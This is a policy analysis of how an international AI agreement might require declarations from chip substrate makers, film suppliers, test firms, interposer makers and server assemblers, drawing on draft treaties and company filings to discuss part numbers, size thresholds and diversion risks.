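# Substrate makers, test firms and server assemblers in AI hardware declarations

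## How an AI chip becomes a server, and where declarations would begin and end

An AI hardware declaration is a formal report that an international AI agreement could require from a state or firm. It would cover the sites that produce AI chips, their capacity, their output and their stocks. No such agreement is in force. Several research groups have drafted one or described how it might work, and they tend to start with hardware, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips that very few plants can make. These chips, called AI accelerators, are packages built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples. An international organisation, the verifying body, would receive and check the declarations. A firm or site that must report to it is a declarant.

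Deciding who should be a declarant takes some knowledge of how an accelerator comes into being, since no single firm makes one.

### From wafer to rack

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a useful example because drafters of agreements often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. Production starts in a logic fab, a plant that prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100's processor on a version of its five-nanometre process, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, is so large that one wafer holds only a few dozen. Technicians test the dies with electrical probes before cutting the wafer and set aside those that fail.

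The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which stack thin memory dies, connect them vertically through the silicon, and sell the stacks as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 has five working stacks.

Logic and memory need thousands of connections finer than an ordinary circuit board can hold. An interposer, a thin wiring layer on which the logic die and the HBM sit side by side, provides these connections. Some designs use small silicon bridges instead. TSMC makes interposers for its own packaging lines, and other firms make them separately. The package substrate sits under the interposer. It is a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a circuit board to accept them. Specialists such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan build substrates with an insulating film between the wiring layers. The film, called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), comes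 from the Japanese food and chemicals company Ajinomoto.

An advanced packaging plant brings these parts together. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines bond the dies and memory stacks to interposers that are still part of a wafer, then saw the wafer apart and mount each piece on a substrate. TSMC passes some of this work to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package or test chips for other companies. The finished packages go to final test, where a test firm, often an OSAT, places each one in a socket, runs it under electrical and thermal stress, and rejects failures before shipment.

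Server assemblers, which are contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do the remaining work. For the H100, each package usually sits on a small module, and eight modules share a baseboard. The baseboard goes into a tray or chassis with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Several of these fill a rack, the cabinet that stands in a data centre. Nvidia's later NVL72 design connects eighteen trays of four accelerators each, so that the whole rack works as one machine. The finished server may carry the Dell or Supermicro brand, or the contract manufacturer may ship it directly to a cloud company.

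### Core sites and outer firms

Most proposals would first cover the core sites, which are logic fabs, HBM lines and advanced packaging plants. The case for starting with them is that there are so few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than twenty facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic, and that only two or three plants are likely to support the process behind most AI chips. Packaging is similarly concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

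The outer firms around the core sites are makers of substrates and film, separate interposer makers, test firms, and board and server assemblers. They hold two kinds of records. A substrate maker's shipments limit how many accelerators a packager could have built from them, but the substrate maker does not directly know how many the packager did build. Test firms and server assemblers handle the packages, so their records can show how many came out of the packaging plant and where they went.

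### What a declaration is for

A declaration gives inspectors a claim to test. Scher and Thiergart describe many verification methods in which the monitored party makes a claim about its activities and grants enough access for the other side to confirm it. This should make it difficult to lie undetected. A written figure helps because, if false, it still has to agree with everything else inspectors can count.

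Declaring also changes what counts as a breach. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention combines an obligation to declare existing facilities with a ban on certain activities anywhere else. Its parties have declared 97 production facilities. The same rule for chips would make an undeclared packaging line a violation in itself, and inspectors who found one would not have to establish how its owners meant to use the output. Older treaties relied on declarations too. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories of capital ships, and parties to START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their weapons.

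The proposals specify in some detail what states would declare about chips already in use. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would prevent states from hiding working chips by declaring them broken. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out a similar duty for a hypothetical treaty and extends it to the machines that make the chips.

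Drafters have written less about what a factory should declare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a form. It proposes a "global compute supply registry" to which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims, and would add inventory audits. A workable production declaration would therefore state where the plant is, what it can make, what it made in the period, what it holds in stock, and who received each shipment. The last item matters most for the outer firms, because the recipient also has a record of each shipment.

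Declarations would start at production, even though the dangerous activity takes place in data centres. The main reason, given in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work, is that many data centres do not train AI, while the chip supply chain has tight bottlenecks and is easier to secure. Figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI show how many chips a search of data centres can miss. Epoch's catalogue of frontier data centres covered facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million chips to a company through ownership, which left 4.5 million without a specific owner. Epoch was looking only for large sites and used public sources, so a state with legal powers would do better. A count that starts at the factory would still avoid much of the searching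 for new chips, but it would not cover chips that have already left the factory.

Chips that report on themselves could eventually take over part of this work, but they are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and four more years to deploy them widely enough. Ansari also warns that the period of such concentrated chip manufacturing is ending. Any agreement that begins soon would have to rely on factory records and physical inspection.

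### How far the published proposals reach

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues is the most explicit text on production. A "Coalition Technical Body", their version of the verifying body, would coordinate monitoring of AI chip production facilities and of "key inputs to chip production". It would track every new chip from fabrication until installation in a declared cluster, and would try to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. The activities the article lists are HBM fabrication, logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves exact definitions to an unwritten annex.

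"Assembly" is ambiguous here because in the chip trade it usually means packaging. The commentary on the article makes clear that server assembly is included. The drafters think a good start would be HBM and logic dies, then the later steps, including server assembly. They give EUV machines as their example of a key input. The treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly identical commentary, so it adds no independent support for the list.

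Set beside the production sequence, the two most detailed lists look like this.

| Stage | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Yes | Yes, with output and sales |
| HBM | Yes | Through the equipment that makes it |
| Interposer | Absent | Only through CoWoS-type packaging equipment |
| Substrate and ABF | Absent | Absent |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | Through bonding and packaging equipment |
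| Final test | Yes, as "testing" | Absent |
| Board and server assembly | Yes, in the commentary | Absent; buyers' records serve as a check |

One serious draft already covers two of the outer groups, but not substrates, film or interposers. The annex could add these as key inputs, or treat an interposer line as part of packaging. Under the same article, AI chip production must halt at facilities where monitoring is infeasible or absent, and may resume only when the technical body accepts the arrangements. If the annex defined production facilities broadly enough to include substrate plants, a dispute over inspectors at one plant could delay accelerators that are otherwise fully accounted for. A lighter duty to report shipments would avoid this.

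Server makers come up again in Appendix D of the draft for a different purpose, finding chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from the server vendors Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. They don't name Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, which leaves a gap wherever a cloud company buys directly from the contract manufacturer. They rate such records as very useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful at 100 or below. For international verification, they rate the records as very useful for clusters as small as 16, partly because even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could check samples of the sales data without copying all of it.

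The supply registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose mostly covers the early stages of the supply chain. Its first tier holds lithography machines, design software and inspection tools. The second covers consumables, including photoresists, process gases and high-purity quartz parts, and the third covers advanced packaging equipment. They present the list as open to additions, but it is odd that a registry that would track quartz parts for a fab's process chambers has no entry for the substrate, the board under every finished package. The proposed cross-checks have a similar gap. Inspectors would compare the registry with fab logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase data from large cloud companies, so the checks would go almost directly from the first major step of production to the last owner. Packages can go missing in between, where test firms and server assemblers handle them.

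Scher and Thiergart would have firms in key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. A thorough assessment of current bottlenecks and crucial actors, rather than a list, would determine which parts are key. Firms would also keep chain-of-custody records of the transfer and storage of components. This rule gives different results from Article VI. Ajinomoto, the dominant supplier of a film that high-end substrates depend on, is a strong candidate for a bottleneck, while server assembly is a rather weak one because many firms compete in it. But server assemblers handle finished accelerators, and Ajinomoto does not. The proposals do not specify whether scarcity or closeness to the finished product should matter more when the two conflict as reasons for wanting a firm's records.

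*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a narrower scheme, a "Secure Chips Agreement". Producers, sellers and resellers of state-of-the-art chips would report transfers to a registry, at first in general and later chip by chip, with a unique digital identifier. Chain-of-custody rules and random audits would follow. The scheme covers trade in chips but includes little about how they are made. Whether it would cover a server assembler could depend on the contract. A firm that buys accelerators and sells them on inside a server looks like a reseller, but one that mounts accelerators its customer already owns may not.

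To see how common production monitoring is, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies of eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight include some form of chip production tracking, seven include a registry of chip locations, and three include inspections of fabs. "Production tracking" may mean anything from a fab's output figures to a full chain of custody, so the count doesn't show whether anyone would ask a substrate maker for its records. The regime Koopmanschap and Barten prefer would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. They judge it technically sufficient today, with a halt to production as the last resort. They do not analyze legal or commercial obstacles.

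Two of the eight proposals take different approaches. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises states to expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment that produces them, and describes a registry of chips and owners. It notes that the registry needs a robust identifier for each chip, because chips are otherwise largely interchangeable. The identifier could be a cryptographic key in the hardware or something as simple as adhesive glitter and a photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), organises verification into six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These layers are sources of evidence about how chips are used and whether anyone has hidden some, not stages of manufacture or a list of firms that must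 report.

### Four violations

The value of another declarant depends on what the verifying body fears. Four violations cover most of the ground.

**Undeclared output at a declared site.** A fab, memory line or packaging plant registered with the verifying body makes more than it reports. It might run extra wafers at night, or write off good packages as scrap. Scher and Thiergart say fab inspections should look for unauthorised production. Inspectors already know the address, but the plant's managers control the logs, so records that someone else keeps are especially useful.

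An undeclared packaging line could join logic dies and HBM stacks into accelerators after they leave declared plants under a false description. This would be a much smaller undertaking than a secret fab, because the hardest manufacturing would already have been done elsewhere. The line would still need bonding machines, which Al Ramiah and colleagues want registered, and interposers and substrates, which they do not mention.

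**Diversion between packaging and installation.** Diversion is the removal of declared or declarable goods to an undeclared place or use. Even if a packaging plant reports its output honestly, accelerators could be diverted before installation from a test floor, warehouse, assembly line or lorry. Smuggling under existing export controls provides close precedents. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

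Losing track of even a small share of chips can matter. The same draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It calculates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, and 1,000 would need less than twelve days. A thousand H100s fill 125 eight-chip servers. Annual production is in the millions, so a loss of that size would be less than 0.1% of output and hard to detect with bookkeeping that relies on totals alone.

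A state could try to build a wholly separate, hidden supply chain, with its own fab, memory line, packaging plant and server factory, and declare none of it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible for now because the plants are so large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. It would become easier if a violation required less computing power, since older and simpler plants would then be enough. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI systems could help develop alternative ways of making chips. Tracking lithography machines is the natural defence. Declarations from outer firms would help expose a hidden chain only if it bought film, substrates or assembly work from a company that also reports to the verifying body, and a state willing to build a secret fab would have strong reason to avoid such purchases.

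## Package substrates and the film inside them

Each finished accelerator needs one substrate, so substrate shipments limit a packager's output whether its packaging line is declared or hidden. Film records are a much weaker check, because ABF also goes into the processors of ordinary PCs, servers and network equipment.

### Building a substrate layer by layer

The industry calls the high-end type a flip-chip ball grid array (FCBGA) substrate, after the grid of solder balls on its underside. Phone and memory chips mostly use smaller, simpler substrates with a different resin.

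Production starts with the core, a stiff sheet of woven glass cloth and resin with copper on both faces. The glass keeps the substrate flat. Resin expands much more than silicon when heated, which can bend the substrate and break the joints above it. For large substrates, makers want cloth woven from a low-expansion fibre called T-glass, which comes mainly from the Japanese firm Nitto Boseki.

Zhen Ding, a Taiwanese circuit-board group, plans to list its mainland Chinese substrate business in Hong Kong. The subsidiary's draft prospectus, which the exchange operator HKEX published in July 2026, describes the following steps. Machines drill holes through the core, plate them with copper, plug them and form the first wiring pattern. They then press ABF onto the surface under heat in a vacuum. The film softens, flows around the copper lines and becomes a dense insulating layer. A laser burns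 holes through it to the copper underneath, some only 40 micrometres across.

The plant next puts wiring on the film. A chemical bath removes resin residue from the holes, and another deposits a thin coat of copper over everything. The plant covers the copper with a light-sensitive mask, exposes the circuit pattern and washes away the mask where the lines should run. Electroplating thickens the copper in those places. The plant then strips the remaining mask and etches off the thin copper beneath it, leaving a new layer of wiring connected to the layer below through the laser-drilled holes.

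The cycle repeats for each further layer, usually on both faces at once to keep the panel from warping. A two-layer core with 20 layers of film, ten on each face, has 22 layers of copper. In Zhen Ding's process, each layer has to align with its neighbour to within ten micrometres, and a flaw in one layer can ruin the unit. After the last layer, the plant adds a protective coating, a finish for the exposed copper and tiny solder balls. The plant then saws the panel into individual substrates, tests them electrically and inspects them by eye or camera. Some designs also have silicon bridges embedded in the substrate.

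Panels would make a poor unit for a declaration. Zhen Ding's subsidiary reports an output of 727,000 FCBGA panels in 2025 but sales of only 123,315. It measures output at the film build-up stage, so a panel probably counts again each time it returns for another layer, though the prospectus does not explain the gap. The number of substrates on a panel also varies widely with their size. A panel about half a metre square has room for perhaps 16 substrates of 100 by 100 mm, or more than 100 of 40 by 40 mm. A verifying body needs the number of finished substrates that pass inspection after sawing.

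### Ajinomoto and the substrate makers

Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for the film, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), an account of a company briefing. The research firm TrendForce (2025) cites the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* for the same share, specifically for the film in GPU and CPU substrates. Ajinomoto makes the film in Kawasaki and at a plant in Gunma Prefecture that opened in 2025. A third plant, in Gifu Prefecture, is due to start operating in 2032 after construction begins in 2028, according to a company announcement reported by TrendForce (2026). Ajinomoto's chief executive has said the company could bring the date forward if customers need it, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. The company can also add shifts at its existing plants.

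Ajinomoto's few plants seem easy to declare, but a declaration limited to them could leave out film held by contractors. According to Quartr, the company makes the resin varnish itself and pays other firms to carry out the remaining steps.

Substrate production is less concentrated. The Taiwan Printed Circuit Association valued the 2025 market for ABF substrates at $7.72 billion and put Taiwanese companies' share at 41.3 percent, according to figures published in 2026 by the trade site I-Connect007. The association assigns companies to countries by headquarters, so it counts Unimicron as Taiwanese. Unimicron's profile on the website of the conference organiser ISES lists factories or service centres in Taiwan, China, Germany, Japan and Thailand. The location of the plant matters more for a declaration, because the state where it stands would have to collect the figures and admit inspectors.

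SemiMedia's *Ibiden to boost AI chip substrate output, rules out U.S. production* (2025) reports that Ibiden is a key supplier of substrates for Nvidia's accelerators and has ruled out making them in the United States. Its largest production site in Japan is at Ono, in Gifu Prefecture. The company opened the plant in October 2025 and planned to start mass production that month, primarily for AI servers, according to an Ibiden statement on I-Connect007. The business information site Envalith describes Ibiden's Philippine plant as the main base for its PC and general-purpose server substrates. A duty that applied site by site could therefore begin with Ibiden's Japanese plants and require little more from the Philippine plant than a statement of what it makes.

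Other producers of large ABF substrates include Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, Shinko Electric in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria. Some are still entering the accelerator business. Samsung Electro-Mechanics changed its main suppliers of core materials in 2025 as part of that effort, according to the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES (2025).

Suzhou Qunce is the largest FCBGA maker in mainland China, with 25.3 percent of mainland FCBGA revenue in 2025, according to a ranking in the draft prospectus it filed with HKEX in June 2026. Unimicron owns 90.44 percent of the company, according to Unimicron's *Board Resolves to Issue Commitments for Subsidiary Suzhou Qunce's Overseas Listing* (2026). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan compiled the ranking for a fee and replaced competitors' names with letters. Its descriptions fit AT&S in second place, with 20.9 percent,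 and Zhen Ding's subsidiary in third, with 12.5 percent. If those matches are correct, companies with foreign parents held the top three positions and almost 59 percent of the revenue.

China's own firms are further behind in FCBGA substrates. Shennan Circuits matches the description of the company with the largest share of the mainland market for substrates of all kinds, but neither it nor Fastprint, another Chinese circuit-board company, is among the top three for FCBGA. Both have built FCBGA lines in Guangdong Province, and on these figures each must have had less than 12.5 percent of the FCBGA market.

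### A shortage, and the buyers who pay for capacity

Demand for these substrates exceeded supply in 2026. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, reported that supply was likely to remain under pressure through 2028. The Taiwanese association blames the shortage on tight supplies of low-expansion glass cloth, low yields and the time customers need to approve a new supplier. The film contains no glass, so the glass cloth shortage affects the substrate's core.

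Estimates of the gap vary widely. Counterpoint Research expected a shortfall of 20 percent before new plants open in 2027. In the Zhen Ding prospectus, Frost & Sullivan forecast that demand would exceed supply by less than 5 percent in 2026 and by about 26 percent in 2030. Both firms sell market research, and Zhen Ding's subsidiary was raising money to expand, so their exact numbers deserve less weight than what substrate makers and their customers have committed to spend.

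Ibiden's board approved about ¥500 billion of investment in electronics for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, mainly at the Ono and Gama plants, according to I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment* (2026). Wang and Kuo report in *Unimicron's 4Q25 profit surpasses combined earnings of first 3 quarters* that Unimicron raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to NT$34 billion. In October it added a NT$10 billion land deal in Hukou, Taiwan (DIGITIMES, 2026).

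Chip buyers are paying for part of the new substrate capacity. Unimicron's customers were rushing to sign supply agreements, mostly for five years, and the company would use their prepayments to build capacity, according to a media report relayed by the investor account AI Gossip (2026). That report is second-hand, but the accounts in Suzhou Qunce's HKEX filing show the same practice. At the end of 2025, Suzhou Qunce held RMB3.1 billion in refundable deposits from customers that had reserved FCBGA capacity, compared with RMB1.95 billion in FCBGA sales for the whole year.

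These deposit agreements could help a verifying body learn which companies substrates are for. Substrate makers sell mostly to packaging companies. Zhen Ding's subsidiary, for example, earned 36.4 percent of its 2025 revenue from a single Taiwanese OSAT. An invoice to an OSAT does not necessarily identify whose chips will go on the substrates. The depositors are companies further along the chain that typically buy substrates through packaging companies. A deposit agreement links them directly to the substrate maker, sometimes years before production.

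Scarcity also makes cheating harder, but a verification system should not depend on it. If every plant is full, a packager that wants 50,000 unreported substrates has to take capacity that another customer has reserved, and that customer will probably complain. In February 2022 Unimicron's chief financial officer told analysts that its capacity was full until at least 2027 (Taipei Times, 2022). The following year the world market for substrates of all kinds fell by 28 percent, from RMB123.5 billion to RMB88.8 billion, according to Suzhou Qunce's industry overview. Long-term contracts evidently did not keep capacity scarce. Buyers who fear a shortage may also stockpile, and substrate shipments then run well ahead of accelerator production.

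### What a substrate maker could declare

Substrate makers are promising declarants because each substrate fits one package design. The pads on top must meet the connections of a particular die or interposer, and the solder balls underneath must match a particular board. Zhen Ding's subsidiary typically starts development and validation work with customers six to twelve months ahead. Suzhou Qunce says full qualification for high-performance CPUs and GPUs usually takes two to four years. By the time volume production starts, the substrate maker has known the design for months or years and has given it a part number.

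A useful declaration would list each relevant part number with its dimensions, layer count and chip designer. The substrate maker would report how many of each part passed inspection, how many it shipped to each customer, and how many it scrapped or kept in stock. A packager that runs extra shifts and hides the output needs extra substrates with the same part number, and the supplier has a record of them. Scrap rates leave some room for error.

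Part numbers would also help detect an undeclared packaging line. Its operators could order an existing substrate, which would raise shipments above what declared packagers received. They could also commission a new one, which would add an unfamiliar part number to the supplier's list, probably after a long period of joint engineering. A state in a hurry could skip some of the reliability testing that commercial customers require, so two to four years is not a reliable minimum. The operators would still have to give a substrate maker the drawings for the new part.

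Limiting the duty to FCBGA substrates would exclude most irrelevant units, such as the cheap substrates used for phones and memory chips. Suzhou Qunce sold 1.46 billion substrates in 2025. Only 17.2 million of them, about 1 percent, were FCBGA, but these brought in 57 percent of its substrate revenue. A company that already counts units by product type could report its FCBGA units without a new system.

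Some features of the business could distort the count. Suzhou Qunce does early FCBGA steps at Huangshi and sends the work to Suzhou, so both plants could honestly report the same goods. It has also bought finished substrates from the rest of the Unimicron group and resold them, so adding up every company's sales would count those units twice. When busy, it sends work to outside firms for drilling or inspection before delivery. Two simple rules would deal with most of this: the site responsible for the finished unit would report production, and a company reselling someone else's substrate would report it as a transfer.

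Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Zhen Ding's subsidiary usually works under strict confidentiality terms, and its public prospectus identifies major customers only by letter. A list of part numbers, customers and volumes would show competitors how many of each chip a company plans to sell. The agreement would need to override these contract terms and keep the returns within the verifying body.

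### Why film totals cannot show AI output

Ajinomoto is almost the only supplier of the film, but its sales can't be converted directly into the world's accelerator output, because the amount of film in a substrate, before waste, is the substrate's area multiplied by the number of film layers.

An accelerator substrate measuring 100 by 100 mm with 20 film layers contains 0.20 square metres of film. A PC substrate measuring 40 by 40 mm with 8 film layers contains about 0.013 square metres. One square metre of film is enough for 5 of the accelerator substrates or 78 of the PC ones, so each accelerator substrate uses nearly 16 times as much film. Counterpoint Research puts the ratio at about 10 to 1 for typical chips, which is consistent with somewhat smaller accelerators or larger PC processors.

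A million square metres of film could therefore go into 5 million accelerator substrates, 78 million PC substrates or any mixture of the two. If a state wanted to conceal 100,000 accelerators, their substrates would need 20,000 square metres of film, as much as about 1.6 million PC substrates. Manufacturers sell well over 200 million PCs a year, so a slight dip in one quarter's sales would free that much film without changing Ajinomoto's total.

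Knowing that a batch of film went into substrates for AI and server chips would not be enough to work out how many substrates it made. Zhen Ding's subsidiary makes substrates for these chips that range from 35 mm across with 8 copper layers to 120 mm across with 26. If they all have two-layer cores, the smallest contains about 0.007 square metres of film and the largest about 0.35, nearly 50 times as much.

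The conversion rate will also change as packages grow. Chips such as Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, may need three to five times the substrate area of 2026 products, according to the South Korean news site Edaily. With the same 20 film layers, the accelerator in the example would then need between 0.6 and 1 square metre of film. DIGITIMES reports that Unimicron's chairman expects substrates to reach 14 times their current size by 2030. Inspectors could mistake a switch to larger packages for a rise in output.

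Film purchases are a poor guide to substrate sales, even within one company. Between 2024 and 2025, Zhen Ding's subsidiary increased its spending with its main ABF supplier by 31 percent, while the number of FCBGA panels it sold rose by 81 percent. Prices, stocks, yields and product mix could all have contributed to the gap. A return from Ajinomoto in square metres would remove only the effect of price.

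Ajinomoto's customer list is more valuable than its totals for finding declarants. The company develops film for each customer, so it must know who uses it. An annual list of the plants that received film, with rough quantities, would take Ajinomoto little work and would identify nearly every high-end substrate maker in the world. Inspectors would have a reason to visit any plant on the list that had never filed a declaration.

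### Choosing a size and layer threshold

FCBGA substrates also go into laptops, cars and network switches. An agreement could limit the duty to substrates above a certain size and number of layers, which inspectors can measure without asking what the chip is for. The ranges that Zhen Ding's subsidiary gives for its products show how well these thresholds would separate AI accelerators from other chips.

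| Use of the substrate | Copper layers | Side length |
|---|---|---|
| PC processors | 6–16 | 20–70 mm |
| Cars and robots | 6–16 | 23–70 mm |
| Network switches and related chips | 8–20 | 21–110 mm |
| AI accelerators, server CPUs and other high-performance chips | 8–26 | 35–120 mm |

A threshold of more than 70 mm and more than 16 layers would exclude every PC and car substrate in this range. It would cover the largest accelerators, including the 100 mm example with 22 copper layers. It would also cover big network switches and could cover large server CPUs, which the company groups with accelerators because their substrates are similar. It would miss accelerators on substrates that are smaller or have fewer layers.

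Raising the limit to more than 20 layers would exclude the switches in the table, but it would also exclude more accelerators. Lowering it to 35 mm and 8 layers would cover the company's whole AI range, along with many PC processors. No limit based on these figures would separate accelerators from the other products.

Substrates for large switches and CPUs are too big a part of the business to treat as rare exceptions. Ibiden expects continued strong demand from AI servers, switching chips and general-purpose servers, according to Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. DIGITIMES's *Unimicron targets record 2026 revenue with ABF and AI system-board push* reports that Unimicron is pursuing growth in both custom AI chips and switches. A total for all substrates above the threshold would combine these products with accelerators, so a rise in switch sales could be mistaken for undeclared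 accelerators.

Part numbers make the overlap manageable. After a maker reports a large substrate, the chip designer can state that it belongs to a switch, and inspectors can check that claim against drawings or a finished package. The maker's form has an extra line, but the accelerator count stays accurate. This favours a fairly low reporting limit. Requiring a report when a substrate exceeds either 70 mm or 16 layers would catch more accelerators than requiring one only when it exceeds both, and would still exclude the PC and car products in the table.

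A company could try to stay below the limit by spreading its dies over several smaller packages. The connections between them would be slower, but a state evading an agreement might accept that. The verifying body would need the power to add a part number that falls below the limit if the chip turns out to be an accelerator. It would also have to review the limit regularly, because Zhen Ding's subsidiary is already developing substrates more than 150 mm across, and the CPUs and switches of 2030 may be larger than today's accelerators.

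### Rival films, glass cores and Chinese supply

Ajinomoto's customer list covers only companies that buy film directly from Ajinomoto. Sekisui Chemical in Japan already sells a competing film, and Suzhou Qunce has completed initial validation of Chinese materials to replace ABF. Buyers can also resell film. Suzhou Qunce has bought ABF from the rest of the Unimicron group, according to the related-party transactions section of its HKEX filing. A hidden substrate plant could stay off Ajinomoto's list by getting film from an earlier buyer or a Chinese supplier.

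None of this would affect a count of substrates, because a substrate with Chinese film still has a part number and a buyer. The verifying body could ask new film makers for customer lists too, but each film maker outside the agreement would make the combined list less useful. If a substitute film succeeded in China, the list would lose coverage there, where foreign inspectors might most want it.

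Glass cores would change the substrate industry more than the film industry. They replace the resin and woven cloth with a solid sheet of glass, which stays flatter as packages get bigger. According to the Taiwanese association, they were still at the validation stage in 2026. Glass is brittle, and manufacturers have trouble plating the holes through it consistently. The association expects the first uses to be in large AI GPUs and custom AI chips, the products an agreement would cover. A rule that defined substrates by their materials could therefore miss some of the most important ones. Defining a substrate as the board between the dies and the circuit board would avoid that, although new glass specialists would have to become declarants.

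Growth in Chinese production is the most serious of these problems. Frost & Sullivan forecasts that mainland FCBGA revenue will rise from RMB7.7 billion in 2025 to RMB23.9 billion in 2030. It estimates that a large substrate plant outside the mainland takes around five years to build and bring into mass production, while Zhen Ding's subsidiary says it needs only two to two and a half years on the mainland. Expansion may not require a new building, since the subsidiary's first Shenzhen plant had equipment for 1.05 million panels a year in 2025 and space for 3.36 million. A capacity declaration would have to include both figures, because a visitor could not tell from outside that a plant had tripled its equipment.

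Technical ability is unlikely to hold these plants back for long. The subsidiary already mass-produces 100 by 100 mm substrates with at least 24 layers. If Chinese substrate makers report accurately, their growth only adds declarants. The danger is coordinated false reporting. When a packager in Taiwan buys from a supplier in Japan, two companies under two governments have to agree on a false number for their records to match. But a state with both a packager and a substrate maker on its territory could order each to leave out the same 50,000 units, and their records would still match.

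Foreign ownership makes unreported substrate sales somewhat harder to hide for now. Unimicron consolidates Suzhou Qunce's accounts in Taiwan, and AT&S consolidates those of its Chinese business in Austria, so hiding large sales would also mean leaving them out of the parent's books. Shennan Circuits and Fastprint have no foreign parent to provide that second record. If an accelerator's substrate, packaging and server all come from companies in a single state, inspectors would need to count substrates at the plant.

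## Interposers and silicon bridges

A package substrate brings power and outside signals to an accelerator, but its wiring is too coarse to connect the logic die to HBM. Nvidia's B200 has eight HBM stacks, each with 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary PC memory module. Each line carries about 8 gigabits per second, which gives the eight stacks a total bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second.

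The lines from one stack cross to the logic die along an edge about 11 mm long. On a high-end substrate, each line and the space beside it take up roughly 20 micrometres, so about 550 lines fit in one layer. TSMC's polymer wiring needs as little as 4 micrometres, according to *CoWoS®*, the company's description of its packaging process, so up to 2,750 lines fit, including the ground lines that shield signals from each other. According to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*, organic substrates also limit signal quality and heat removal.

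### Silicon sheets, polymer layers and bridges

TSMC's original design, CoWoS-S, puts a sheet of silicon, called an interposer, under all the dies. Fine copper wiring on top of the interposer connects the dies to each other. Vertical copper connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and outside signals through it. A cross-section of Nvidia's older A100 in SemiAnalysis' *ai expansion supply chain analysis* shows tiny solder bumps above the interposer and larger ones below it.

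Large silicon interposers are difficult to make. A lithography machine can expose only about 26 by 33 mm at once, an area called a reticle field, so the fab has to stitch several exposures together. One defect can ruin the whole interposer. TSMC offers CoWoS-S up to 3.3 reticle fields, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends the other two versions of CoWoS for larger sizes.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with a redistribution layer, a thin stack of polymer and copper wiring. CoWoS-L also uses polymer and copper for most of the area, but adds small silicon bridges where the connections between dies are densest. TSMC has produced CoWoS-R in volume since 2023 and CoWoS-L since 2024. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) examined a B200 taken from a Supermicro server and found that it used CoWoS-L, the first time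 Nvidia had used bridges instead of a full silicon interposer.

Intel's version, EMIB, uses silicon bridges instead of an interposer, set in cavities in the package substrate under the edges of the dies they connect. Intel has long made the bridges in its own fabs. A newer form, EMIB-T, adds through-silicon vias to the bridge. SemiAnalysis expects Google to use it in the TPU v9 and considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators. Cutting the cavity and covering the bridge with film are steps in substrate manufacturing, so bridges may travel from Intel's fab to a substrate plant before they reach a packaging line.

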